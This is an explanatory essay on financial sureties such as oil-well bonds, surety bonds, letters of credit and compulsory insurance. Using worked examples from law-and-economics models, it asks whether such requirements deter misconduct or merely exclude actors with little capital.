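# Do financial sureties deter misconduct or only sort actors by their capital?

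## What financial sureties are and three things they can do

A financial surety is a guarantee that a person or firm must provide in advance so that money is available if they misbehave or cause harm. It may be a deposit, a promise from a bank or insurer, an insurance policy, or proof of wealth. Governments require sureties from oil drillers, owners of hazardous-waste sites, drivers, defendants awaiting trial and some foreign visitors, and some proposals would also require them from companies that develop advanced AI. Supporters argue that the money can pay for damage and that people and firms with something to lose will take more care. Critics object that the requirement keeps out anyone who cannot raise the money, even if they are careful.

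The Bureau of Land Management, which leases US federal land for oil and gas drilling, requires every operator to post a bond before it disturbs the ground. If the operator walks away, the government can use the bond to plug the wells and restore the site. Under a 2024 rule, the minimum bond is $150,000 for a single lease or $500,000 for all of an operator's leases in one state, according to the bureau's *Oil and Gas Bonding*. These minimums are the same for large and small operators.

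Suppose that two operators work in Wyoming. The small one has five wells on four leases and owns $600,000 in all. The large one has 1,000 wells and billions of dollars. Separate bonds for the small operator's four leases would total $600,000, so it chooses the cheaper statewide bond, as does the large operator. Each must provide a $500,000 guarantee. That is $500 a well for the large operator and $100,000 a well for the small one, which is more than the $71,000 that the Bureau reports as the average cost to taxpayers of plugging a well and restoring the surface. The guarantee could tie up most of the small operator's assets, but only a tiny share of the large operator's.

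The small operator may raise the money and then plug its wells promptly to get the money back. It may fail to raise the money and quit, when it would otherwise have abandoned its wells. Or it may fail and quit even though it would have plugged every well. Fewer wells are abandoned in the first two cases but not in the third, and fewer operators remain in the last two.

Regulators have recently moved in opposite directions on minimum bonds. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposed returning to the old minimums of $10,000 per lease and $25,000 per state, largely to help small operators. In September New Mexico's State Land Office raised its minimum to $150,000, according to KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026). Operators there had been able to cover potentially hundreds of wells with bonds of $10,000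 to $25,000.

### Who pays whom

With a **cash bond**, the operator hands over its own money or securities. The Bureau of Land Management calls this a "personal bond" and accepts cashier's checks, certified checks, certificates of deposit and US Treasury securities. Its *Bonding Information for Federal Oil and Gas Leases* (2025) describes how an operator posts a Treasury note. The operator buys the note through its bank, which transfers it to the Bureau's account at the Federal Reserve. Neither the operator nor the bank can access the note there without the Bureau's consent, but the operator still receives interest twice a year. The operator also signs a power of attorney that lets the Secretary of the Interior apply the deposit to any default.

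If the operator defaults, the Bureau takes the proceeds of the note to cover the loss. This is called forfeiture, and it may use up all or part of the bond. If the operator cleans up, the Bureau approves the final abandonment and releases the note. Many decades may pass before that release, according to *Bureau of Land Management Should Address Risks from Insufficient Bonds* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. A statewide bond is released only after the Bureau has approved the last of the operator's sites in that state.

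A cash bond costs an honest operator the extra return the money could have earned elsewhere. If the operator could make 12% a year by drilling and the Treasury note it posts as a bond earns 4%, a $150,000 bond costs it $12,000 a year. The economist Lucas Davis stresses in *Modernizing Bonding Requirements for Natural Gas Producers* (2012) that a producer never gets an insurance premium back, while a bond is the producer's own money and comes back if the producer behaves well.

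A **surety bond** involves three parties. According to the North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Surety Bonds*, they are the principal, who owes the obligation; the obligee, whom the bond protects; and the surety, the insurance company that issues the bond. The principal pays the surety a premium, which depends on the size of the bond and the principal's finances. The surety pays the obligee, here the government, only if there is a breach, and then covers the government's costs up to the bond's face value. Some bonds let the surety do the work instead. Under the rules in the EPA's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage and Disposal Facilities*, a surety that has issued a "performance bond" for a hazardous-waste site may either carry out the cleanup or pay for it.

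The surety then seeks repayment from its client. Before issuing a bond, a surety generally has the client and related people or companies sign an agreement to repay anything the surety pays out. *The Distinction Between Suretyship and Insurance* concludes that the surety therefore loses money only if the client fails to perform and neither the client nor the co-signers can repay. A presentation by the broker HUB International describes the premium as a fee for credit. A surety underwrites like a lender. According to a passage in the American Bar Association's *Bond Provisions and General Indemnity Agreement*, it examines the client's balance sheet and expects no losses. It may also demand collateral.

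With a **letter of credit**, a bank takes the surety's place. The operator arranges the letter with its bank, which typically charges a fee and may want collateral. The bank promises to pay the government on demand. Under the Bureau's sample letter, an official need only send a signed statement that the operator is in default and that the amount is reasonable. The bank checks the paperwork but does not inspect the well before paying. The letter renews automatically every year unless the bank gives 90 days' notice. If the operator has found no replacement 30 days before the letter expires, the Bureau may draw the full amount, so a bank that loses confidence in its client cannot end its obligation before the Bureau has a chance to collect. After paying, the bank seeks repayment from the operator, as it would on a loan.

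**Compulsory liability insurance** sends the money along another route. The party pays a premium every year, and if it harms someone the insurer pays the victim up to a set sum. The same EPA rules require every hazardous-waste facility to have coverage of at least $1 million for each sudden accident and $2 million for a year's accidents together. Owners of landfills and similar units need a further $3 million and $6 million for slow leaks. (Owners may also meet these requirements with the other instruments.)

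An insurer normally has no right to reimbursement from the client it insures, because the client paid it to take over the loss. The exception is deliberate harm. *Suing Your Own Insured*, by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, gives the example of an owner who burns down a building for profit, whom the insurer may sue. Otherwise the insurer recovers its costs from all its clients together. If 100 clients each have a 1% chance of causing a $500,000 loss, the insurer needs $5,000 from each, before expenses, to cover the one expected loss. A surety company with the same 100 clients would try to collect the $500,000 from the one who failed. This difference is the source of moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

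Under a **minimum asset requirement**, the party shows that it has enough assets and goes ahead without handing over any money. One version of the EPA's financial test requires a tangible net worth above $10 million and at least six times the estimated cleanup costs, an investment-grade credit rating, and enough assets in the United States. The firm must submit updated figures within 90 days of the end of each fiscal year. After a breach, it pays out of whatever it then has. Because no money has been set aside, if the firm passes the test and goes bankrupt months later, the authority is left with an ordinary claim in bankruptcy.

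The instruments differ most clearly when something goes wrong. In the table below, an operator has met a $150,000 requirement and then accidentally causes a spill that costs $100,000 to clean up.

| Instrument | Whose money pays at first | Who bears the cost if the operator is solvent | Who bears it if the operator has nothing else left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bond | The operator's deposit | The operator | The operator, through the deposit |
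| Surety bond | The surety company's | The operator, who repays the surety | The co-signers, or else the surety |
| Letter of credit | The bank's | The operator, who repays the bank | The bank, less any collateral |
| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer's | The insurer | The insurer |
| Minimum asset requirement | The operator's | The operator | The victims or the public |

A solvent operator ends up paying in every row except the insurance one. If the face value covers the damage, the public is exposed only in the last row.

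### Why ordinary liability is not enough

The threat of a court order to pay for harm gives a firm enough reason to be careful only if the firm has the money to pay. A party is judgment-proof when it has too few reachable assets to pay for the harm for which it may be liable.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the standard example of a person with assets of $100,000 whose activity has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. The expected harm is $10,000. But he can lose only the $100,000 he has, so his expected liability is 1% of that, or $1,000, which is a tenth of the expected harm.

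As a result, he decides badly both whether to take part and how much care to take. If the activity is worth $4,000 to him, he will go ahead because his expected liability is only $1,000, although others lose $10,000 on average. If a $300 safety device lowers the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.9%, it saves $1,000 in expected harm but only $100 in expected liability, so he does not buy it.

A firm is judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the harm it may cause, so a large firm can be judgment-proof as well as a poor one. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) describes an electric utility with assets of $100 million that may build a nuclear plant able to cause losses in the billions, only because its own loss stops at $100 million. The problem is common among gas drillers. Davis counted 104 companies drilling deep horizontal and directional gas wells, the kind that involve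 hydraulic fracturing, in March 2012, and 51 of them were drilling a single well. BP could set up a $20 billion fund for cleanup and compensation after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but most of these drillers would go bankrupt after one severe accident. The problem is worse because a well's revenue arrives early and its damage may come to light years later, when the company may no longer exist.

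Judgment-proof parties will not solve the problem by buying insurance voluntarily, either. In Shavell's 1986 example, a person with $30,000 might be liable for $100,000. If he buys full coverage, seven-tenths of his premium covers losses he would never have had to bear. That makes insurance a bad purchase for him, which is a main reason for making it compulsory. In the 2005 example, requiring the person with $100,000 to buy $500,000 of coverage raises what he pays in advance from nothing to $5,000, half of the expected harm. He will then stay out of an activity that is worth only $4,000 to him.

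### Deterrence, sorting by risk and sorting by capital

The **deterrence effect** of a surety is the change it causes in the conduct of those who stay in the activity, such as when an operator plugs its wells to get its deposit back. Davis considers this a more important benefit of bonds than the money for cleanup. Its strength depends on how the amount at stake compares with the cost of behaving well. An operator with a $10,000 bond and a well that costs $20,000 to clean up saves $10,000 by walking away, unless the government pursues it for the rest. The GAO used $20,000 as the typical cleanup cost for a low-cost well, and in 2018 about 84% of the federal bonds that it could match to wells were worth less than that per well. The deterrence effect can also be negative, if insurance makes the people who stay more careless because moral hazard outweighs any incentive from the premium.

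The other two effects concern those who leave or never enter. **Sorting by risk** mainly excludes those who would have done more harm. **Sorting by capital** excludes those with less money, whatever their conduct. Shavell gives a pure case of sorting by capital. A person whose activity is worth more than the $10,000 of harm it is expected to cause should go ahead, but if he owns less than $10,000, he cannot pay the premium for full coverage. The activity's value may not help him pay, because the benefit may not be money, as for many drivers, or may arrive only after he has started.

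These two forms of sorting are easy to confuse because someone with few assets has little to lose in court and so has less reason to take care. A rule based only on money may therefore remove many of the most dangerous parties without measuring danger. Whether it does depends on the industry, since poor firms may be reckless or simply small and new.

The choice of instrument also affects who is shut out. A minimum asset requirement of $500,000 excludes someone with $100,000, whereas an insurance requirement of $500,000 lets him in for a $5,000 premium if his risk is 1%. If his risk were 5%, a fair premium would be $25,000, and he might reconsider. An insurer that can tell careful clients from careless ones therefore sorts partly by risk, at least among those who can afford the premium. A surety company sorts more by capital if it judges clients mainly as a lender would.

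The Bureau's 2026 proposal to cut its minimum bonds contains both kinds of claim. The Bureau concedes that lower minimums could weaken operators' incentive to behave responsibly and restore their sites, which is a claim about deterrence. It also reports comments that the higher bonds were "potentially unobtainable for a large number of small operators" because of collateral demands, high premiums and weak credit, which is a claim about sorting by capital. The Bureau would set low minimums and raise individual bonds after reviewing each operator's record and wells. Troy Shelley, a Republican state legislator interviewed in Utah Public Radio's *Lower oil and gas bonds on federal land could cost taxpayers billions* (2026), wants small producers to be able to enter the industry without the public paying for their failures.

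Each of the three effects requires a different comparison. A test for deterrence compares each group's conduct before and after the rule, using only parties who were active in both periods. A test for sorting by risk compares the earlier records of parties who left with those of parties who stayed. A test for sorting by capital compares parties with equally good records to see whether those with less money were more likely to leave. A rule can have all three effects at once, so finding one does not rule out the others.

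### An example with 100 firms

In a hypothetical industry of 100 firms, 80 are well funded, and each has a 2% chance of an accident in a given year. The other 20 are thinly funded, and each has a 6% chance. The expected number of accidents is 80 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.06 = 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8 a year.

The government now requires a bond, and 12 of the thinly funded firms close because they cannot raise it. If the other firms change nothing, the 80 well-funded firms still account for 1.6 expected accidents and the remaining eight thinly funded firms for 0.48, a total of 2.08. Expected accidents have fallen by about a quarter, although no firm has become more careful. If the 88 remaining firms also cut their accident rates by a quarter, the total falls to 1.56.

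| Case | Firms | Expected accidents a year | Average rate per firm | The same 88 firms, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bond | 100 | 2.80 | 2.80% | |
| 12 thin firms leave, nobody changes conduct | 88 | 2.08 | 2.36% | 2.08 → 2.08 |
| 12 leave, the rest cut their rates by a quarter | 88 | 1.56 | 1.77% | 2.08 → 1.56 |
| 12 leave, the rest become a quarter more careless | 88 | 2.60 | 2.95% | 2.08 → 2.60 |

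In the fourth row, every firm still in business has become more dangerous, but there are fewer accidents than before the bond because the closure of 12 risky firms more than offsets the added danger. A regulator who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the bond had worked as a deterrent.

The average rate per firm is a better guide, but it can also mislead. In the second row, it falls from 2.80% to 2.36% only because the mix of firms has changed. The last column avoids this problem by following the same 88 firms throughout. Those firms had 2.08 expected accidents before the bond, and any difference afterwards comes from a change in their behavior.

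If the thinly funded firms were instead as safe as the others, with a 2% accident rate, the industry would start with 2.0 expected accidents a year and have 1.76 after 12 firms left. Accidents would fall by 12%, in line with the number of firms, while the rate per firm stayed at 2%. This would be sorting by capital alone, because accidents would fall only through a reduction in the activity, and closing 12 firms at random would have the same effect. If an accident costs $1 million, each closed firm would have caused $20,000 of expected harm a year, and closing it would be a loss to society if its work was worth more than that. For the risky firms with a 6% rate, the threshold is $60,000, so excluding even the most dangerous firms is not always a gain.

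Total harm can fall even when a surety rule deters no one. A study of deterrence must therefore follow the same actors before and after the rule and compare them with similar actors the rule did not affect, since a fall in the oil price or a new safety technology can change everyone's conduct at once. It must also track who took over the work of the firms that closed. If well-funded firms take over the business of the 12 that closed and run it at their own 2% accident rate, they add 0.24 expected accidents, and the total in the second row rises from 2.08 to 2.32.

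Chance also makes deterrence hard to detect. An industry that averages 2.8 accidents a year would have two or fewer in nearly half of all years even without a bond, so one good year after a new rule is very weak evidence of deterrence. Serious accidents are rare in most of the industries where governments demand sureties, so researchers need either thousands of firms or a more frequent sign of misconduct to distinguish deterrence from luck.

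## The argument that a surety only sorts

In the example of 100 firms, a bond cut accidents by a quarter without making any firm more careful. A skeptic can argue that every financial surety works this way. The argument has three premises:

1. A surety deters a party only if it puts at stake something that the party did not already stand to lose.
2. Anyone who can post the surety already owned that wealth, and could already lose it to fines and lawsuits.
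3. Anyone who cannot post the surety cannot take part.

If all three are true, a surety only changes who takes part. People who don't post one leave, and those who do have no more reason to be careful than before.

Suppose a regulator demands a $500,000 bond from a trucking company with $2 million in the bank. If one of its trucks spills chemicals and causes $500,000 of damage, the company loses $500,000 whether a court takes the money from its bank account or the regulator takes it from the bond. The bond therefore gives it no new reason to check its brakes. A company with only $50,000 has more reason to neglect its brakes, because it can't lose more than that. But it can't post the bond, so it closes.

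### The argument as a model

Shavell gives a mathematical version. Each person in his 2005 model decides whether to engage in a risky activity and how much care to take. Let *x* be the cost of the care he takes, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, *h* the harm an accident causes, and *y* his assets. After an accident he owes *h* but cannot pay more than *y*, so he pays whichever is smaller, written min(*y*, *h*). He therefore chooses the *x* that minimizes

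*x* + *p(x)* · min(*y*, *h*).

The cost to society is *x* + *p(x)* · *h*, where *x* is what an actor spends on care, *p(x)* is the probability of harm, and *h* is the size of the harm. The actor's own expected cost is the same if his assets at least equal the harm. If they do not, he is judgment-proof, and he takes part too readily and with too little care. The lower his assets are, the less care he takes and the higher the cost to society (Shavell, Proposition 1).

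Suppose that an accident would cause $1 million of harm, that its chance is 10% if a person takes no care, and that every $693 spent on care halves the chance. One more dollar of care then lowers the chance by a thousandth of its current level. Spending that dollar benefits the person as long as the chance multiplied by what he would lose is more than $1,000. Someone who would lose $100,000 therefore stops when the chance reaches 1%, and someone who would lose the full $1 million stops at 0.1%.

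| Assets | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | His own expected cost | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0 | 10% | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| $50,000 | $1,609 | 2% | $2,609 | $21,609 |
| $100,000 | $2,303 | 1% | $3,303 | $12,303 |
| $500,000 | $3,912 | 0.2% | $4,912 | $5,912 |
| $1,000,000 | $4,605 | 0.1% | $5,605 | $5,605 |

If the government now requires assets of $100,000, the first two people must stop and the other three carry on as before. With one person in each row, the average chance of an accident falls from 2.66% to 0.43%, although nobody has become more careful.

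A cash bond gives the same result in this model. Someone with $500,000 who deposits $100,000 of it loses the deposit and then the other $400,000 after a $1 million accident. His total loss is still $500,000, so his best choice of care is the same. (Shavell also lets people meet the requirement with insurance, which can raise or lower care depending on whether the insurer can observe it.)

### When it is worth excluding the poorest

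In Shavell's model, the state can see how much a person owns, but not how careful he is or how much he gains from the activity. If it could see care, it could regulate care directly and would not need an asset requirement.

Excluding someone benefits society only if his gain is smaller than the cost he imposes. In the table, the person with $50,000 would take part without the requirement if he gained more than $2,609, while the cost to society is $21,609. The requirement is therefore right to exclude him if he gains $10,000 but wrong to do so if he gains $30,000, even though he takes too little care.

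According to Shavell's Proposition 2, some requirement is better than none if and only if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when people take no care. This is because people who own nothing have nothing to lose, so they all take part, however little they gain, and take no care. When they take part, society receives their average gain but bears the full expected harm, which is $100,000 in the example. If it is not worth excluding even these people, it is not worth excluding anyone, because people with more assets cause less harm and take part only if they gain more.

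The best requirement may be far below the possible harm. If everyone gained $20,000 from the activity in the example, the state should exclude only those who cost society more than $20,000. The best requirement would then be about $55,000, even though an accident causes $1 million of harm.

Shavell also proves that the best requirement is always lower than the harm. In the example, someone with $900,000 has nearly the same incentives as someone with $1 million, and the cost to society is only about $6 higher. He wrongly takes part only if his gain is between $5,500 and $5,611, and the loss to society is then tiny. But if his gain is $20,000, excluding him costs society more than $14,000. Lowering the requirement slightly below $1 million therefore does more good than harm.

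This result counts against a 1976 proposal by the legal scholar Richard Posner. As Lynn LoPucki notes in *The Death of Liability* (1996), Posner suggested that every corporation engaged in dangerous activity should post a bond equal to the highest reasonable estimate of its probable liability for accidents. In Shavell's model, requiring that much wealth would keep too many people out of the activity.

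A minimum asset requirement can also wrongly exclude firms. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements* (2002), an earlier version of the same work, also considers firms that differ in both production costs and assets. A requirement removes some firms that produce cheaply but have little capital, which reduces supply and raises the price of the product. The requirement may still be worthwhile if the victims are strangers, such as people living near a chemical spill, but it generally does harm if they are the firm's own customers. Customers who know that a firm could not compensate them will pay it less or buy elsewhere, and wealthy firms have a reason to publish certified accounts so that they can charge more. Customers therefore do not need the state to exclude thinly funded firms.

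### When care limits the size of the accident

Care in Shavell's model makes an accident less likely but does not make it smaller. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, instead model care that reduces only the size of the accident. For example, a warehouse owner cannot stop lightning from striking but can decide how many chemicals to store under one roof.

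Suppose the chance of a fire is 10% whatever the owner does. The fire causes $1 million of harm if he takes no care and $200,000 if he spends $30,000 on care. An owner with $400,000 could pay for the smaller fire twice over. But taking care has an expected cost to him of $50,000 ($30,000 plus 10% of $200,000), while taking no care has an expected cost of $40,000 (10% of everything he owns), so he takes no care.

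Care is cheaper for him only when 10% of his assets is at least $50,000, so he needs $500,000. Kim and Koh's general formula for this threshold is the cost of care divided by the chance of an accident, plus the harm that remains when he is careful. Here that is $30,000 ÷ 0.1 + $200,000 = $500,000.

Care rises gradually with wealth in Shavell's model, but here it jumps at $500,000. An owner with $499,000 takes no care and causes $100,000 in expected harm, while one with $500,000 takes full care and causes $20,000. A slightly lower requirement would therefore admit people as dangerous as the poorest. If the people just below the threshold who want to take part gain less than $100,000 on average, the best rule excludes everyone below $500,000. Kim and Koh conclude that a complete ban on judgment-proof people can be the best policy, and that the right requirement may exceed the harm careful people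 cause.

This makes the case for excluding people stronger without making the rule a deterrent. Owners with $500,000 or more were already careful.

### Wealth that is gone before judgment

Both models assume that a court can make a person who owns $500,000 pay all of it, but people can often move their wealth out of reach first. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes how New York taxi owners did this in the 1990s. A medallion, the license to run a cab, was worth about $275,000, but many owners had borrowed so much against their medallions that accident victims could recover little. Owners of large fleets also split them into many companies with two or three medallions each, so that a victim could sue only one small company.

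Che and Spier use a small example to show how this affects care. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which then earns him $200. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm, and care that costs him $18 lowers its chance from 20% to 10%. After an accident, the lender takes the medallion and the victim takes the $200. Care therefore saves the entrepreneur an expected $20 (10% of $200), so he pays the $18. But he can also borrow $200 against his future earnings and spend it. An accident would then cost him nothing, so he saves the $18 by being careless, which adds $100 to the expected harm.

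A bond would change his choice. If the city required a $200 deposit that his lenders could not claim, he could even post the $200 he had borrowed. Without an accident, he would repay the lenders from his assets and get the deposit back. After an accident he would lose the deposit, so taking care would again be worth $20 to him.

The same reasoning applies to the person in the table who owns $500,000. If courts can reach only half of that, he behaves like someone with $250,000, and his chance of an accident is 0.4% instead of 0.2%. If he posts a $400,000 bond, he can lose the whole bond and half of the remaining $100,000. With $450,000 at stake, he lowers the chance to 0.22%.

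Scholars disagree about how common such shielding is. LoPucki argues that most people and businesses are judgment-proof or could become so between the start of a lawsuit and the judgment. They can pledge their property to lenders, put it in subsidiaries or move it to foreign trusts. Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University, replies that companies will rarely make such arrangements with independent parties because of taxes, bad publicity and the risk of personal or criminal liability. He accepts that owners have a reason to make them with companies they control, but he thinks existing law can deal with those afterwards. The statistics are also mixed. Che and Spier cite a study that attributed a 20% rise in the number of small US corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large companies handing risky work to small ones. They also cite a study that found that the oil industry became more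 integrated as liability grew.

A change in US law offers a better test, because it altered how much wealth liability could reach for some plants and not for others. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed the conditions under which a parent company must pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. Courts in some regions already used a narrow standard, so the ruling mattered mainly elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2020) compares plants in the two sets of regions before and after the ruling. Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' plants released 5–9% more toxic chemicals into the ground over the next five years than the comparison plants. They also made 15–17% fewer production changes that reduce pollution, while their output stayed about the same. The rise in releases was concentrated among the less solvent subsidiaries,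 where the parent's liability matters most.

The comparison follows the same plants over time, so the closure of dirty firms cannot explain the result. Plants polluted more when less of their owners' wealth was at stake. A bond that puts wealth back at stake should therefore reduce pollution. However, Akey and Appel did not study bonds, and firms may respond differently to losing protection than to gaining it.

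The evidence on corporate structure itself is weaker. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* describes a study in which each added layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is only an association, and companies may be placing their dirtiest plants in subsidiaries.

### A bond compared with a fine

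Governments also fail to collect many of the penalties they impose. The US Securities and Exchange Commission announced a record $8.2 billion in penalties and other payments in 2024, but more than half came from a single case against Terraform Labs, a failed crypto company that is unlikely to pay.

Suppose a firm can gain $200,000 by breaking a rule and has a 25% chance of being caught. If it would forfeit a $1 million bond when caught, its expected loss is $250,000, which is more than the gain. A $1 million fine would create the same expected loss if the government always collected it. If the government collects only a third, the expected loss falls to about $83,000, and the firm can expect to profit from breaking the rule.

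That average can hide large differences between firms. A regulator that fined all three firms in the table below would collect one of the fines.

| Firm | Money at the start | Money within reach at judgment | Expected loss from a $1 million fine | Expected loss from a $1 million bond | Effect of replacing the fine with the bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $250,000 | $250,000 | None |
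| B | $1 million | Nothing, because the owners have taken it out | $0 | $250,000 | Firm B now obeys the rule |
| C | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | About $0 | Cannot post it | Firm C closes |

The skeptic is right about firm A, which could already lose its money, and firm C, which has none. The bond deters only firm B, which has the money when it applies for permission but would not have it by the time of a judgment. How much a bond deters depends on how many firms are like B. A low collection rate does not show how many there are, because it may reflect many firms like B or many like C.

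The bond also has to be large enough, and the government has to be willing to collect it. With a 25% chance of being caught, firm B breaks even at a bond of $800,000. If officials forfeit a $1 million bond for only 70% of the violations they discover, the expected loss is $175,000, which is less than the $200,000 gain, so firm B breaks the rule.

### Owners who put in more capital

A firm may have few assets because its owners have kept most of their wealth elsewhere. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, models such firms and finds that requiring owners to put a minimum amount of their own money into the firm can reduce accidents. This minimum equity requirement and an equivalent rule that makes lenders pay part of the damage are the most efficient of the rules he compares.

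In Boyer and Laffont's *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (1995), the owner of a firm chooses safety measures that the lender cannot see. He has a reason to choose good ones because he keeps more if nothing goes wrong than he does after an accident that bankrupts the firm. The more of his own money is in the firm, the larger that difference is. Pitchford assumes that the owner can hide any wealth outside the firm at no cost, so an equity requirement exposes money that nobody could have reached before.

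Suppose an owner with $500,000 has put $100,000 into his firm. With the accident chances used earlier, his chance of an accident is 1%. If the government requires $300,000 of equity and he adds $200,000, the chance falls to about 0.33%. The same owner runs the same firm more carefully, so this is deterrence. The effect could be larger in Kim and Koh's setting, where the warehouse owner with $400,000 takes no care. If he had another $100,000 out of reach and had to put it into the business, he would switch to full care.

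Pitchford's argument is consistent with the premise that a surety must put something new at stake, but it shows that the requirement itself can bring in that stake. Shavell assumes that people's assets are fixed, so those who fall short must leave, whereas Pitchford allows owners to raise more money and stay. Shavell acknowledges that real firms can raise capital, and concludes that the best requirement would then be higher, because a given requirement would exclude fewer people who ought to take part. It would still be lower than the harm, because raising capital is costly.

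That cost can exceed the benefit, making the requirement a bad rule even though it deters carelessness. If the extra $200,000 would have earned eight percentage points more a year elsewhere, the requirement costs the owner $16,000 a year. If the accident chances are also yearly, the lower risk saves society only about $5,600 a year after subtracting the extra spending on care.

Pitchford's result also depends on his assumptions. Boyer and Laffont object that he treats the owner's wealth as given, although his analysis suggests that people with little wealth would end up owning hazardous firms. According to Che and Spier, some of his main results do not hold in a later model by Tracy Lewis and David Sappington that allows a wider range of accidents and loan contracts. A firm can also pay out its equity as dividends, so an equity requirement works only if the regulator keeps checking. A deposit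 held by the government does not have this weakness.

### Borrowing the stake

A firm without $1 million may still be able to post a $1 million bond if a surety company or a bank promises the money. LoPucki gives 1% as the usual price of a low-risk bond, so this one would cost $10,000 a year. But a surety company expects its client to repay any loss, so LoPucki concludes that "only a well-capitalized debtor can obtain a bond." If he is right, such promises help wealthy firms avoid tying up cash but do little for firm C.

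He thinks the exclusion would be severe if governments required proof of financial responsibility throughout the economy. Only the wealthiest could freely start businesses, competition would weaken, and prices would rise.

A personal guarantee from the owner can help a firm get a bond it could not get on its own. LoPucki observes that banks routinely ask the owners of small companies to guarantee the company's loans, so limited liability protects the owners from accident victims but not from the bank. A surety company that asks for the same guarantee puts the owner's house and savings behind the bond. If firm C's owner has $2 million of personal wealth, the firm can then post the bond, and the owner has a new reason to obey the rule.

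If a lender provides the stake without collateral or a guarantee, the firm can enter but may have little to lose. The lender will also charge for the risk, which can leave the firm with even less to lose. In Che and Spier's taxi example, a lender who would not be repaid after an accident asks for about $333 back on a $300 loan. That leaves the entrepreneur with $167 to lose instead of $200. Taking care then saves him $16.70 but still costs $18, so he stops doing it. An unsecured bond can therefore let in firms that lack capital without deterring misconduct, unless the surety company can observe its client's conduct and set the price or refuse the bond accordingly.

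### Where other penalties already bind

Even a bond that puts new money at stake does not change behavior if the party already had enough reason to obey the rule. Suppose the firm that could gain $200,000 by breaking the rule also has an operating license worth $5 million in future profits, which it would lose if caught. With a 25% chance of being caught, it already faces an expected loss of $1.25 million. A $1 million bond raises this to $1.5 million, but the firm would have obeyed anyway. If tying up the money costs 8% a year, the firm pays $80,000 a year for a bond that prevents no misconduct. The threat of prison can make a bond equally unnecessary for an individual with no money.

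But the value of a license can fall. An oil company with a nearly empty field has few future profits to lose, just when it must pay to plug its wells. A bond that added nothing in the field's early years may then be the main thing the company stands to lose.

The argument assumes that a surety deters only by adding to what a party stands to lose, which is true in all of these cases if a more certain loss counts as a larger one. It also assumes that the posted wealth was already at risk. That is true of established firms whose assets will still be there at judgment, and of anyone whom a license or the criminal law already deters, but not of owners who can empty a company before a judgment or who keep most of their wealth outside it. The assumption that those who cannot post a surety must leave is true where surety companies demand full collateral, but not where an owner's guarantee or new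 capital can make up the shortfall. A bond should therefore deter most in industries where wealthy owners work through small, short-lived companies, and mainly sort where the small companies' owners are poor as well.

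## Whether an insurer or surety company makes its client more careful

A firm with almost no money can still have a reason to be careful if an insurer has to pay for the harm and charges the firm according to its conduct. The skeptic overlooks this by counting only the wealth that the firm itself can lose.

In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 in assets would not buy a $300 device that lowers his chance of an accident from 1% to 0.9%, because it saves him only $100. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover and the insurer checks whether he has the device, installing it cuts his premium from $5,000 to $4,500, so he buys it. His incentive is still too weak, because he saves $500 while the device prevents $1,000 of expected harm. The insurer never pays more than $500,000, so it has no reason to offer a larger discount.

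### When the insurer can see how careful the client is

Shavell adds insurance to his model in the form he found in most of the statutes he examined. A person may take part only if his insurance cover and his remaining assets together reach a required sum, *z*. If he owns *y*, pays a premium *π* and buys cover *c*, the rule is

*y* − *π* + *c* ≥ *z*.

Someone who owns less than *z* buys just enough cover to meet the rule, because any more would make him pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If *z* is no greater than the harm, an accident costs him everything he has left, *y* − *π*, and costs the insurer *c*. A fair premium equals the chance of an accident times the cover, or *p(x)* · *c*. His total expected cost is the cost of care plus the premium plus his own expected loss:

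*x* + *p(x)* · *c* + *p(x)* · (*y* − *π*) = *x* + *p(x)* · *z*.

His own wealth no longer appears in the formula, so if he can pay the premium, he takes as much care as someone who owns *z*.

In the earlier example, where each $693 spent on care halves the chance of an accident, a person with $50,000 in assets left that chance at 2%. If he must have $500,000 in cover and assets combined, he lowers it to 0.2% and pays a premium of about $900. A requirement to hold $100,000 in assets would have excluded him from the activity.

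Shavell proves that when insurers can observe how careful their clients are, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement (Proposition 4). In the same example, if everyone gains $20,000 from the activity, the best asset requirement is about $55,000. Suppose the state instead requires $1 million in cover and assets, the full harm. A careful client pays a premium of at most about $1,000 for that much cover, so everyone who met the old rule can meet the new one. People who own between $55,000 and $1 million now take full care, whereas under the old rule those who owned less took less care. Many people with under $55,000 can also take part, and they take full care too. If full cover had cost more than $55,000, the state could have required a smaller amount with a premium of exactly $55,000. That rule would have excluded the same people as the asset requirement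 and made the others more careful.

Requiring cover for less than the full harm is sometimes better, however, because it lets in more of the people who ought to take part but can't afford the premium for full cover. The requirement should never exceed the harm, because clients would then spend too much on care (Proposition 3).

This affordability problem mostly disappears for firms that can borrow. A firm that expects a $30,000 profit and causes $10,000 of expected harm can borrow the $10,000 and repay it from the profit. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance for the full harm is then desirable, provided that insurers can observe how much care firms take.

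His other qualification is that compulsory insurance, like an asset requirement, tends to do harm if the victims are the firm's own customers, who already pay less for a product they know to be dangerous. How well this price pressure works depends on whether customers can judge the product's risk and the firm's ability to pay.

### When the insurer cannot see it

If the insurer can't tell a careful client from a careless one, it charges both the same premium, and cover then reduces care.

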